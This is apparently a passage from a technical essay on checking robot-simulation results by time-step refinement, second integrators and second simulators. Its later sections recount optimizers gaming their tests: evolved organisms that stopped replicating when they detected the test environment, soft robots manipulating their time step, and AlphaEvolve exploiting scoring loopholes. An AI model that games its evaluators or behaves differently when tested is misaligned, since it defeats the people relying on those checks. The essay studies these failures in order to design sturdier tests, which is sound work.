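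The researcher could look for a half-step rule that gives G when applied twice, but there may be several. For example, if a wheel with one painted spoke makes half a turn between frames, a quarter turn in either direction reproduces every frame when applied twice, so the model doesn't determine where the spoke is in between. In other cases there is no suitable rule. If G turns each number x into −x, no continuous rule on the number line gives G when applied twice.

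Some next-frame models output a change to add to the present frame. Halving the time step by adding half the model's output at each of twice as many steps treats the model as an Euler-trained neural ODE whose training step is the frame interval. If a researcher did this with a model that predicted the oscillator perfectly at 0.1-second intervals, the simulated oscillator would lose 39 percent of its energy over ten seconds. The test would cause this loss, since the original predictions were exact.

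Retraining on frames that are closer together produces a different model, so a change in the outcome could come from the new data or the new training run rather than the shorter time step. It is better to train one model that takes the length of the time step as an input. The researcher can then compare one prediction over 0.1 seconds with two successive predictions over 0.05 seconds. If the results differ, at least one is wrong, but matching results show only that the model is consistent with itself.

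In video models that build each frame by gradually removing noise, the number of noise-removal passes also looks like a time step. Adding passes can change how accurately the program computes each frame, but it doesn't change the interval between frames.

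## Which errors survive refinement, and does a second integrator or simulator catch them?

An error survives refinement if it is still present in the limit as the physics step h shrinks. The Euler-trained oscillator converged smoothly to a motion with false friction, and simulators with hand-written equations can also converge to a wrong answer. Rerunning the behavior with a second integrator catches some errors that a few halvings of the step would miss, but the equations stay the same. A second simulator also changes the equations, so it can reveal more errors, but its results are much harder to interpret.

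### Sliding bodies that hover

In several widely used simulators, a body that slides across a floor floats slightly above it. The exact equations for contact with friction are hard to solve reliably, so these simulators approximate them with a convex problem that they can always solve. *An Unconstrained Convex Formulation of Compliant Contact* (2021), the paper on the SAP solver in the robotics toolkit Drake, credits this approximation to Anitescu and notes that it makes the contact depend on sliding velocity. MuJoCo uses a related formulation.

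Castro, Han and Masterjohn (2023), in *Irrotational Contact Fields*, explain why the dependence arises. In a convex formulation, the contact forces are the slopes of a single function of the velocities, and such slopes must satisfy

∂F/∂vₙ = ∂N/∂s

Here N is the normal force, F is the friction force along the direction of sliding, vₙ is the speed at which the bodies separate, and s is the sliding speed. Under Coulomb's law, pressing the bodies together increases the friction, so the left side isn't zero. The right side can't be zero either, so the normal force would have to change with sliding speed, which it doesn't under Coulomb's law.

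In SAP, the normal force depends on vₙ − μs instead of vₙ, where μ is the coefficient of friction. A body that slides at 2 meters per second with μ = 0.5 therefore gets the same push from the floor as one moving into it at 1 meter per second. SAP's contact is a spring with a damper:

N = k · [−φ − (h + τ) · vₙ]

φ is the gap between the bodies (negative when they overlap), k is the stiffness and τ is the dissipation time, which sets the strength of the damping. The step h appears because the solver uses the gap it expects at the end of the step. For a body sliding at constant height, −μs takes the place of vₙ, and the floor stops pushing only when the gap reaches

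φ = μ(h + τ)s

In one test, Castro and colleagues drop a steel ball that is also moving sideways at 2 meters per second, with μ = 0.5 and a dissipation time τ of 1 millisecond. The table shows the formula's results for this ball at the three step sizes they used, along with results for two other dissipation times.

| Physics step h | Hover with τ = 0 | Hover with τ = 1 ms | Hover with τ = 10 ms |
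|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 10 mm | 11 mm | 20 mm |
| 2 ms | 2 mm | 3 mm | 12 mm |
| 0.4 ms | 0.4 mm | 1.4 mm | 10.4 mm |
| Limit | 0 | 1 mm | 10 mm |

At τ = 1 millisecond, the height falls by 8 millimeters with the first refinement and by 1.6 with the second. The observed order is exactly 1, as expected for a first-order method. Richardson extrapolation gives a limiting height of 1 millimeter, so even a refinement test that works perfectly would confirm that the ball floats.

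In the simulations, SAP's error in the ball's path also stopped shrinking as the step was reduced. The same happened with a box on an oscillating conveyor belt. Whenever the box stopped sliding, it dropped from its hover and the normal force spiked. Castro and colleagues state that the hover in MuJoCo's formulation also grows with dissipation and persists at small steps. They add that earlier work had found hovering unacceptable for simulating four-legged robots. An optimizer might use the hover to slide a foot over a small ridge, although none of these studies reports such a case.

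Numerical analysts call a method with a lasting error like this inconsistent. The hovering ball is unintended, but it affects a refinement test as if it had been deliberately written into the model.

### A grasp that holds for too long

Castro and colleagues offer two replacements for SAP's contact model. In the first, Similar, the hover vanishes as h shrinks, but sliding multiplies the contact stiffness by 1 + μds, where d is a damping setting. With the ball's settings (d = 500 seconds per meter), the contact is about 500 times too stiff when the ball lands, at any step size. In the second, Lagged, which CENIC uses, sliding doesn't affect the normal force.

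They compared the two models on a robot hand that held a bronze rod and moved it in a small circle until the rod fell out, and measured how long the grasp lasted. With damping and a step of 0.2 milliseconds, Similar overestimated this time by about 30 percent, almost entirely because of the false stiffness. At 10 milliseconds its total error was smaller, because the ordinary stepping error shortened the grasp and partly canceled the error from the false stiffness. Refining the step would therefore move the result toward a wrong limit.

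Lagged has the opposite weakness. In a test based on Painlevé's sliding rod, it was the least accurate model at the largest step, and at steps above 1 millisecond it could miss the impact. But its error shrank as the step did, so a refinement test would have revealed the error.

### Soft floors, slipping feet and missing shapes

Ordinary modelling errors also survive refinement. If a floor has a contact stiffness of 10,000 newtons per meter, a 15-kilogram robot standing on one foot sinks 1.5 centimeters into it at every step size. A gait that uses the floor's springiness to bounce will therefore pass the refinement test. Similarly, if a robot's forearm has no collision shape, it can pass through the robot's body at any step size.

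Friction errors can be harder to detect. In *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a controller for a four-legged robot with an arm. In MuJoCo, the robot's feet slid even while it stood still, which they attribute to the engine's soft contact model. They nearly eliminated the sliding by raising a setting that controls how firmly friction resists slipping, from 1 to 100. The robot then tracked its commands more smoothly, but they consider the resulting grip unrealistic. Results at either setting could converge as the time step shrinks, so refinement would not show which setting is closer to a real floor.

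### Changing the integrator

Switching to another integrator changes how the simulator solves the equations but leaves the masses, forces and contact model the same. If two quite different integrators give the same outcome, that is good evidence that both solved the equations accurately, because their errors would rarely match. If the outcomes differ, at least one is inaccurate, and the researcher should refine the time step in both. If they then converge to different values, one method may be inconsistent or contain a programming error, or the equations may have more than one solution.

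Some engines calculate the contact forces first and use the integrator only to advance the state with those forces, so the hover remains under every integrator. With these engines, the researcher has to change the contact solver too. Drake offers SAP, Similar and Lagged for this.

A second integrator can reveal errors, as in the gripper test by Kurtz and Castro described earlier. In the explicit Runge-Kutta run, noisy contact forces were the only sign of a problem before the gripper dropped the peg.

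This is probably because the whole grip came from an overlap of only 0.01 millimeters, the difference between the peg's width and the narrower gap between the fingers. A tolerance of 10⁻³ corresponds to roughly 1 millimeter, a hundred times that overlap, so an error far too small to notice in the peg's position could remove the grip entirely. When a behavior depends on holding something, the researcher should compare forces as well as positions.

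### Damping that hides an instability

Changing the integrator is most useful when the original one adds false damping. Implicit Euler uses the rate of change at the end of the step instead of the start:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + h · f(xₖ₊₁)

Explicit Euler multiplies the energy of a frictionless spring by 1 + ω²h² at each step, and implicit Euler divides it by the same factor. This energy loss makes implicit Euler very stable, but it can also make an unstable robot look stable.

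Suppose a badly tuned controller makes a robot's leg shake ten times per second, and the shaking grows at a rate of 1 per second, which multiplies it by about 2.7 every second. The table gives the growth rate that each of three integrators would produce. A negative rate means the shaking dies out.

| Physics step h | Implicit Euler | Explicit Euler | Trapezoid rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | −6.7 | +8.6 | +0.98 |
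| 2 ms | −2.9 | +4.9 | +1.00 |
| 1 ms | −1.0 | +3.0 | +1.00 |
| 0.5 ms | +0.01 | +2.0 | +1.00 |

Under implicit Euler, the shaking dies out at any time step longer than 2a/(a² + ω²), where a is the true growth rate and ω the angular frequency. That threshold is about 0.51 milliseconds here, so the robot would stand steadily in a refinement test at 4, 2 and 1 milliseconds. The controller would pass if the test recorded only whether the robot fell.

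A single run with the trapezoid rule would show the shaking grow, even at 4 milliseconds, because the rule never turns growth into decay in a linear system like this one. The researcher could also measure the decay rate in the implicit runs. Extrapolating the rates at 2 and 1 milliseconds to a zero time step gives about +0.98, very close to the true growth rate.

Robot simulators often use implicit methods for the stiffest forces, partly for speed. Drake's contact solvers, for example, treat joint springs and damping this way. When Kurtz and Castro tried a version of CENIC based on the trapezoid rule, it conserved energy better but took 5 to 20 times longer on a bin of hard objects, because it needed small steps to stay stable. A method that slow is still practical for checking one finished behavior.

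False damping is a particular risk when an optimizer tunes a controller's gains, which set how strongly the controller reacts to errors. High gains often improve tracking until the robot starts to shake, and an implicit integrator can hide the shaking. But if the shaking comes from a delay in the real motor's electronics, no integrator will reveal it unless the model includes the delay.

### Changing the simulator

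A second simulator usually has different contact equations, a different solver and different default settings. Kurtz and Castro dropped a model of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, onto the ground with its motors off. In MuJoCo, with a 1-millisecond step and default settings, the robot sank up to 31 millimeters into the ground. In CENIC, with a fixed step of the same length, it sank 6.4 millimeters.

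The two programs simulated different floors, so this doesn't mean that MuJoCo solved its equations less accurately. By a rough calculation, with MuJoCo's default contact time constant of 20 milliseconds, a body that lands at 2 meters per second sinks about 1.5 centimeters into the floor, however small the time step. Kurtz and Castro describe the test as a comparison of speed, and both simulations looked plausible.

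If a behavior fails in the second simulator, the cause could be numerical error in either program, a difference between their equations, or a mistake in converting the robot model. Refining the time step in both simulators helps distinguish these causes. If the simulators converge to different results, their models differ, and the researcher can match their settings one at a time until the results agree.

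In *SKooP* (2026), a study of learned walking, the training simulator, Isaac Gym, gave the motors' spinning parts no inertia by default, and this value caused failure in MuJoCo. With an inertia of 0.005 kg·m², none of the reported MuJoCo runs failed. Refining the time step in Isaac Gym would have left the inertia at zero.

If a behavior succeeds in both simulators, it probably doesn't depend on a flaw that only one of them has. But the simulators may share flaws. MuJoCo and SAP both let sliding bodies hover, so a behavior that exploits hovering could succeed in both. Both simulators may also load the same robot file, with the same wrong mass or missing collision shape.

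### Evolved controllers in several simulators

Adrian Boeing and Thomas Bräunl used the differences between simulators to make evolved controllers more reliable. Boeing's *Design of a Physics Abstraction Layer* (2009) describes software that runs the same robot in many physics engines. He tested thirteen engines on friction, bouncing, collisions and joints, and none performed adequately on everything. Walking controllers evolved with several engines outperformed those from earlier approaches. Controllers for an underwater robot performed better when evolved with several models of the water than with only one.

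Boeing and Bräunl (2012), in *Leveraging multiple simulators for crossing the reality gap*, propose evolving controllers in several simulators at once, so that a controller has to work across the range of physics produced by their differences. This changes what the optimizer selects, whereas a check in a second simulator tests a behavior the optimizer has already chosen.

Eaton (2016), in *Bridging the Reality Gap*, made this kind of check and then tried the kicks he had evolved on a real robot. He evolved them for the Nao, a small humanoid, in the simulator V-REP with the Bullet physics engine. He picked ten effective ball kicks at random from one evolutionary run and repeated them in a second simulator, Webots, which uses the ODE physics engine.

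| Result in Webots | Kicks | Result on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 5 | 4 stable, 1 not |
| Unstable in some runs | 3 | 2 fell, 1 worked but was unsteady |
| Unstable in every run | 2 | Both fell |

Five of the ten kicks failed in Webots, including four of the five that failed on the real robot. If the unsteady kick counts as a success, a match at least this good would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the evidence is only suggestive. Eaton also ran the real robot more slowly than the simulated ones to protect it. After this test, he would no longer normally try a motion on the real robot unless it had worked in both simulators.

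### How often sound controllers fail elsewhere

Eaton's kicks were fixed sequences of poses. Learned controllers fail in a second simulator so often that such a failure is weak evidence of an exploit. In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained controllers for a humanoid robot to imitate 14 motions. They matched the friction, motor settings and time step across simulators as closely as they could. An attempt failed if the average distance between the robot's body and the intended motion ever exceeded half a meter.

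| Trained in | Success in Isaac Gym | Success in Isaac Sim | Success in Genesis | Success in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100% | 32% | 23% | 50% |
| Isaac Sim | 14% | 96% | 60% | 4% |
| Genesis | 4% | 72% | 100% | 12% |
| Isaac Sim and Genesis | 40% | 100% | 100% | 10% |

Controllers trained in one simulator succeeded in at least 96 percent of attempts there, but in only about 30 percent on average in the other three. Time-step errors probably did not cause most of this loss. A controller trained with only one kind of contact may be unable to balance with another. Some results also depended heavily on the choice of second simulator. The Isaac Sim controllers were fairly reliable in Genesis, but nearly all of them failed in MuJoCo.

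The controllers trained in both Isaac Sim and Genesis succeeded every time in those simulators, but in only 10 percent of attempts in MuJoCo. Agreement between two simulators is therefore weak evidence if the controller trained in both. Adding Isaac Gym to the training raised success in MuJoCo to 56 percent. Randomly varying physical parameters during training may not have the same effect. On one of the motions, controllers trained this way in a single simulator succeeded in only 10 percent of MuJoCo attempts, while those trained in all three simulators succeeded every time.

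Lei and colleagues also report that their controllers worked on the real robot. They trained those controllers with both several simulators and random parameters, and they report no real-world failures for comparison, so the paper doesn't show whether success in MuJoCo predicts success in reality.

The study by Liu and colleagues shows that the second simulator can have its own errors. With the arm held low, the four-legged robot twisted rapidly from side to side in Isaac Gym. The average error in its turning speed was 0.23 radians per second, compared with 0.12 in MuJoCo. The real robot didn't keep twisting, so MuJoCo was closer to reality here. But with the arm held high, the real robot's body shook more as it did in Isaac Gym than as it did in MuJoCo. Rerunning the twisting robot in Isaac Gym with smaller time steps would have helped show whether the twisting was a numerical error.

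No simulator is the best check for every task. *Traversing the Reality Gap via Simulator Tuning* (2020) reports that different physics engines did better on different tasks, even after their settings had been fitted to real measurements. In *Sim-to-Sim-to-Real Transfer for Small Autonomous Vehicles*, a Duckietown project, training driving models in a detailed simulator and testing them in a simple one gave a rough estimate of how they would perform on real vehicles. Training in the simple simulator and testing in the detailed one worked much less well. Even the first method wasn't reliable enough to replace real tests.

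A conventional simulator can be a valuable check on a behavior found in a learned model. In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a neural network predicted stable walking for a controller that failed catastrophically in the physics simulator used as the ground truth.

### Accounting for energy and momentum

The energy check described earlier for chaotic runs works for any behavior and needs no second simulation. It requires that, over any stretch of motion,

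change in energy = work done by motors and outside forces − losses to friction and damping

The energy here includes motion, height and any compressed springs.

The two sides rarely match exactly. When a constant force F acts on a mass m for T seconds under semi-implicit Euler with time step h, the work, calculated as force times distance, exceeds the gain in kinetic energy by F²hT/(2m). For a force of 10 newtons acting on 1 kilogram for one second, the mismatch is 0.05 joules out of 50 at a step of 1 millisecond. The researcher should therefore calculate the mismatch for a conventional gait first, then look for a much larger one in the optimized gait.

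Tracking energy separately for each contact is more sensitive than tracking only the total. The floor does mgμτs of work to lift a sliding body to its hover height of μτs, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Friction removes the same amount of energy in τ seconds. If τ is 1 millisecond, the work of lifting would be too small to notice in the total for a ten-second run. But a hard, level floor should do almost no net work on a body through its normal force, so the lift would be easy to see in a record of the work done by that force alone.

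Checking the energy balance can't reveal a missing collision shape or a wrong friction coefficient, because energy can still balance perfectly in a simulation with the wrong parameters. Checking momentum can't reveal the spurious energy added when an engine pushes two overlapping bodies apart with equal and opposite forces, because their total momentum stays the same.

Momentum sets limits that are easy to check. While a robot is in the air, its angular momentum about its center of mass should stay constant, apart from the effect of air resistance. On level ground, friction limits its horizontal acceleration. Over any period in which its center of mass starts and ends with the same vertical velocity, the average normal force equals its weight, so its average horizontal acceleration can't exceed μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction. With μ = 0.5, the limit is 4.9 meters per second squared.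 If an optimized runner's average acceleration over such a period is higher than this, and it pushes against nothing but the floor, the simulation has violated its friction law.

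## Can an optimizer learn to pass the test?

An optimizer can learn to pass a refinement test if the test's results affect which behaviors it keeps. No published case appears to involve a refinement test, but related cases are well documented. Evolved robots obtained a coarser time step by changing their bodies, and evolved programs behaved differently inside a test environment. AlphaEvolve, a search system that writes programs, exploited the numerical methods used to score it.

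### Testing once and selecting repeatedly

If a researcher tests only the finished behavior, the test does not influence the search. Testing every candidate during the search and discarding the failures makes the search favor behaviors that pass. These include sound behaviors and those that exploit an error unrelated to the time step, such as a missing collision shape.

Lehman and colleagues describe another error, probably of this type. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft as they land on a carrier. Evolution almost immediately produced solutions that applied an enormous force. The number was too large for the program to store, so it sometimes rolled over to zero, and the simulator calculated almost no stress on the aircraft or pilot. A smaller time step would probably not have exposed the error, because the force would still have been too large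 to store.

Suppose a search produces 1,000 high-scoring candidates, of which 900 are discretization exploits, 90 are sound and 10 exploit an error that does not depend on the time step. The refinement test rejects 95 percent of the discretization exploits and passes everything else. Both types of exploit score so well that they leave twice as many offspring as sound behaviors do, and the program tests these offspring in the next round.

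| Stage | Discretization exploits | Sound behaviors | Step-independent exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| After round 1 | 31% | 62% | 7% |
| After round 2 | 4% | 79% | 17% |
| After round 3 | 0.3% | 69% | 31% |
| After round 4 | under 0.1% | 53% | 47% |
| After round 5 | under 0.1% | 36% | 64% |

The first two rounds greatly improve the population. After that, sound behaviors make up a shrinking share of it, because the step-independent exploits reproduce faster and the test never removes them.

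The figures in the table apply if a discretization exploit passes by luck, because its offspring then have the same 5 percent chance of passing. If it passes for a reason that its offspring inherit, such as a false gain just below the threshold, they all pass too. In that case, the share of sound behaviors peaks at 62 percent after the first round and falls to 45 percent after the second.

A researcher can cause a slower version of this problem by hand. Suppose every search returns a false behavior that has a 5 percent chance of passing the test, and the researcher adjusts the settings and searches again after each failure. The chance that a false behavior passes within 20 searches is 64 percent.

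### Soft robots that changed their own time step

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved the bodies of soft robots built from cells. As Lehman and colleagues recount, the simulator saved computation by estimating how coarsely it could simulate each robot. It treated robots with more cells as less stable and gave them a smaller time step.

The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which led the simulator to use a large time step. Their bottom cells could then sink into the ground between steps without the simulator detecting the collision. When it detected the overlap, it pushed the cells back up, adding energy that the robots' own movements had not supplied. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

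To repair the simulator, the researchers increased the damping when a robot touched the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot, and adjusted the calculation of the time step to reduce ground penetration. The extra damping absorbs some of the false energy, but it also changes the physics for robots that don't exploit the error. The larger minimum size limits how coarse the time step can become. Adjusting the calculation comes closest to fixing the cause, though Lehman and colleagues do not say whether the new step still depended on the number of cells, or which repair mattered most.

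A behavior must not influence the accuracy of the simulation used to judge it. A refinement test can break this rule if it halves whatever step the simulator used. Suppose a simulator uses 10 milliseconds for a small robot and 1 millisecond for a large one. Halving the small robot's step gives 5 milliseconds, which is still five times coarser than the large robot's original run. Testing every candidate at the same absolute step sizes avoids this.

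A behavior can also affect accuracy through the solver. For example, a robot that presses many bodies together may push the contact solver to its iteration limit, which leaves a larger error in each step. Error-controlled integration deliberately lets the motion determine the step size. This is sound if the error estimate covers the errors that matter, but the position-only estimate that Kurtz and Castro use could allow long steps even when impact speeds are wrong.

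### Organisms that stopped replicating during the test

Charles Ofria's digital organisms, also described by Lehman and colleagues, were small computer programs that copied themselves. Performing certain tasks let them run faster and so replicate faster. They are only an analogy, because the test measured how fast they replicated and did not involve time steps.

Ofria wanted to study how the organisms adapted to a high mutation rate without improvements in replication speed confusing the results, so his system paused at every mutation and ran the mutant in an isolated test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

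Replication rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main environment.

He next gave the test environment random inputs from the same distribution as the main one. This helped, but replication rates kept improving because organisms evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test and then benefiting from the task. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each organism's lineage and immediately deleting any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

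A robot's controller is not normally given the physics time step, but it might infer it. With fixed contact settings in the Open Dynamics Engine, for example, a body sinks less deeply into the floor at a smaller step, so a controller with a precise enough height reading could respond differently. This is conjecture, since no controller in the cases described here did so.

Such a controller would fail an ordinary refinement test, because its outcome would change with the step. It could pass a weaker test that only sets a minimum distance for the fine run. If the minimum were 8 meters, the controller could walk 8 meters at the fine step without exploiting the simulator, then exploit it to cover 12 at the coarse step, and the optimizer would rank it by the 12. Ranking candidates by the fine run removes that advantage.

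A controller that used an exploit only occasionally would be harder to catch, because the exploit might not appear in a small set of test runs. Ofria's final repair suggests checking the energy balance in the runs that determine the score, instead of relying on a separate test.

### How AlphaEvolve exploited its scoring programs

In each round of AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites programs, an automatic evaluator scores what they produce, and the best programs become the starting point for the next round. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied it to 67 mathematical problems and reported that it exploited loopholes in the scoring, which they call a "cheating phenomenon". One cause was that a condition that should hold everywhere, such as a function being positive, was checked only at separate points. Such sampling leaves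 gaps much like those between time steps, although none of the evaluators was a refinement test of a moving body.

In the clearest case, AlphaEvolve had to find a function f that made the following score as large as possible:

min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx, divided by (∫ |f(x)| dx)²

The numerator measures how much f overlaps with a shifted copy of itself, at the shift where the overlap is smallest. Mathematicians had already proved that no function can score above 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. In every attempt, AlphaEvolve eventually proposed a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and scored above the proven limit.

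Georgiev and colleagues do not describe these functions in detail, but one could work as follows. Numerical integration evaluates a function at a finite number of points. If the function has a narrow dip at each of the points used for the denominator, the computed area is much smaller than the true area, and the score rises.

This was the first problem they tried, and they did not return to fix it. They write that they would now search only bounded functions that are constant over intervals of a fixed length, a setup that had improved the known bounds on several related problems. For such a function, the area is a finite sum. The overlap changes linearly as the shift moves from one multiple of the interval length to the next, so its lowest value always occurs at a shift the evaluator can check.

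Sampling can also be safe if something limits how much a function can change between samples. In another problem, the evaluator sampled the size of a polynomial at many points around a circle, and the researchers rechecked the finished results with more points. Bernstein's inequality limits how fast a polynomial of degree 100 can change, which guarantees that the largest of 100,000 evenly spaced samples is within about 0.3 percent of the true maximum.

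The moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can pass around a corner in a corridor, is closer to robotics. An evaluator that checked only widely spaced positions could miss the shape cutting through the corner, just as a simulator can miss a body tunneling through a wall. For a three-dimensional version, Georgiev and colleagues broke the path into very small movements and rigorously checked which parts of the shape stayed inside the corridor throughout. They estimated the shape's volume at 1.84 and proved that it was at least 1.81.

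### Known steps, loose thresholds and incomplete error measures

AlphaEvolve also shows what can happen when a test always uses the same cases. One problem was to find the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover an n × n grid while leaving exactly one uncovered square in every row and column. The method was supposed to work for every n, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares, but one of them performed inconsistently at other sizes. The researchers had chosen the sizes themselves, so this was not cheating. A search that rewards passing at h, h/2 and h/4 could similarly produce behaviors that work at those time steps but not at others.

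A loose threshold lets the optimizer keep a false gain. According to Terence Tao's blog post on the AlphaEvolve project, *math discovery at scale*, the system exploited "overly forgiving scoring of approximate solutions", including an evaluator that accepted approximately equal distances as equal. In a different geometry problem, Georgiev and colleagues guarded against rounding problems by giving the worst possible score to any arrangement in which two points were too close together or three points were nearly in line.

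The false gain can be larger than the test's threshold. Suppose a test allows an outcome to fall by up to 10 percent when the step h is halved, and an optimizer adjusts the frequency of the frictionless spring to get the most energy from explicit Euler. It can choose a motion with an energy ratio of 1.23 at h and 1.11 at h/2. The drop is 10 percent, so the motion passes, but the true ratio is 1 and the false gain is 23 percent.

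Scoring the extrapolated limit would correct most of this error, but the optimizer could then raise its score by making the coarse run worse. For a first-order method, the extrapolated value is twice the result at h/2 minus the result at h, so a behavior that covers 8 meters at h and 10 at h/2 would score 12. Extrapolation is therefore safer as a check on a finished behavior than as a reward.

An optimizer can also reduce the error it is scored on while leaving a more important error large. Dovelos (2026), in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, trained a neural network to predict the voltage at each point of a grid around a heart electrode held at 1 volt. In one test the median error was 0.36 millivolts, but the electrode's impedance, calculated from the predicted voltages, was 98 to 99 percent too low.

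The reason was that some grid cells were only a nanometer wide. An error of 0.1 millivolts across such a cell produces a false electric field of 100,000 volts per meter. Training had minimized errors in voltage, but the impedance depended on differences between neighboring voltages. The training did not reward a wrong impedance, so this was an oversight rather than an exploit. A search that directly rewarded high or low impedance could have exploited the same error.

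### Secret, random and held-out steps

Keeping the step sizes secret does little unless they also change between rounds. If the program uses the same steps in every round, selection still favors behaviors that pass at those steps, even if the step sizes are hidden from both the optimizer and its designer.

The earlier tunneling example shows how much random steps can help. At a step of 0.625 milliseconds, the point got through the wall at 36 percent of starting phases. If the test always uses this as its finest step, an optimizer can adjust the timing so that the point gets through every time.

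The test could instead divide each 10-millisecond control period into a random whole number of steps between 16 and 32 and shift the starting position at random. The point would then get through in about 11 percent of runs, and its chance of getting through three runs in a row would be about 0.1 percent.

The random shift matters because every permitted step size places a sample at the start of each control period. Without the shift, an optimizer could time the point to reach the wall just after that sample. The point would then pass through the wall whenever the period contained 24 steps or fewer, which is 53 percent of the time.

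Choosing the time step at random is much less useful if all the possible steps are coarse. At steps of 2.5 milliseconds or more, the point gets through at least 84 percent of the time, so three random runs would all miss the tunneling at least 59 percent of the time. Randomizing the step also does not help detect errors that are the same at every step size.

Researchers can also randomize the step size during training so that an exploit tied to one size gains less, but the exploit may still raise the average reward. If it adds 50 meters at the coarsest tenth of the step sizes and loses 1 meter at the rest, it gains 4.1 meters on average. Scoring each candidate by its worst result over several step sizes removes this incentive, although in a chaotic task the worst result may be due to chance.

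Randomization did solve one of the problems that Lehman and colleagues describe. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The experiment always alternated food and poison, and networks evolved that ignored the objects and alternated between eating and not eating. Randomizing the order easily fixed this, because alternating was then no better than guessing. Random inputs had failed against Ofria's organisms because they still benefited from performing a task occasionally. Whether random physics steps would work therefore depends on whether an exploit that fails at some steps can still help overall, and none of these experiments tested that.

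A held-out test uses step sizes, and preferably an integrator, that the search did not use. The researcher runs it once, on the finished behavior. The test is necessary even if the training program has its own solver check, because the optimizer may have adapted since the last check, as the neural differential equations described earlier did. If the behavior fails and the researcher uses the result to guide another search, the test is no longer fully held out, and the next behavior needs a new one.

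### Exact and interval checks

Interval arithmetic covers the points between samples by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. It rounds every range outward, so the range always contains the true value. Suppose a program has to prove that x² − x + 0.3 is positive for every x from 0 to 1. Over the whole interval, x² and x each lie between 0 and 1, so the calculated range is −0.7 to 1.3. Because that range includes negative numbers, the program splits the interval in half and tries each half again. Once the pieces are 1/32 wide, every calculated range lies above zero.

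*Cross-Shift Analysis for Unrelated-Machine Weighted Completion Time* (2026), a paper on scheduling jobs across machines, uses this method to prove an inequality for a continuum of values. This check cannot miss a narrow spike, because each range covers every point in its piece.

Exact arithmetic also removes rounding errors, but it is slower. In one problem, Georgiev and colleagues weighed a fast floating-point evaluator that AlphaEvolve might exploit against a slower one that used exact fractions. A compromise is to search with the fast evaluator and check the winner exactly. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) did this for a bound on how quickly computers can multiply large matrices. After the search, a separate program rounded the solution to fractions, recalculated everything exactly, and replaced each logarithm with a bound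 rounded in the safe direction. Such a check protects the published result, but the search may still have wasted time on candidates that only the fast evaluator accepts.

In some problems an exact check is fast enough to run on every candidate. *Certificate-Based Verification of Pulsed Field Ablation Models* (Dovelos, 2026) requires a solver to return evidence with its answer. For the heart electrode, the evidence consists of a voltage field that matches the specified electrode values and a current that conserves charge exactly. The energy of the voltage field gives a lower bound on the true impedance, and the energy of the current gives an upper bound. A separate checker calculates both bounds with interval arithmetic, and a fast version of the checker takes 4 to 15 percent of the solver's time.

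Dovelos tested the checker on five versions of a correct program, each with a different one-line bug. All five converged as the grid became finer, and one gave an impedance only 0.2 percent from the true value. The checker rejected two because their boundary values were wrong, and refuted the other three because the impedance they reported lay outside the guaranteed bounds. A program written by a language model never solved the equation, yet its answers converged to a value about 1.5 million times too small. The guaranteed bounds for this program were too far apart to support any answer. No optimizer had selected these programs for passing a test, but a search that rewarded only convergence would not have penalized them.

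Even this checker could be exploited if the reward were badly chosen. When a solver returns only a voltage field, another program calculates the current. A field that is zero everywhere except at the boundary then receives an upper bound correct to four decimal places. An optimizer scored on that bound would get a perfect score without solving anything, so the reward would have to depend on the distance between the upper and lower bounds. The checker also relies on a written specification and can't detect a wrong conductivity or geometry in it.

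The theorem behind these bounds applies to steady, linear problems, not to a robot in motion. Interval methods can follow a smooth motion through time, but the range they compute must widen at least as fast as neighboring trajectories separate. For the unbalanced walker described earlier, a range that starts as narrow as a rounding error would widen to a centimeter within seconds, and impacts could split it into several possible outcomes. For most robots, it is more realistic to check short stretches of motion or single facts, such as whether two bodies could have passed through each other between two recorded positions.
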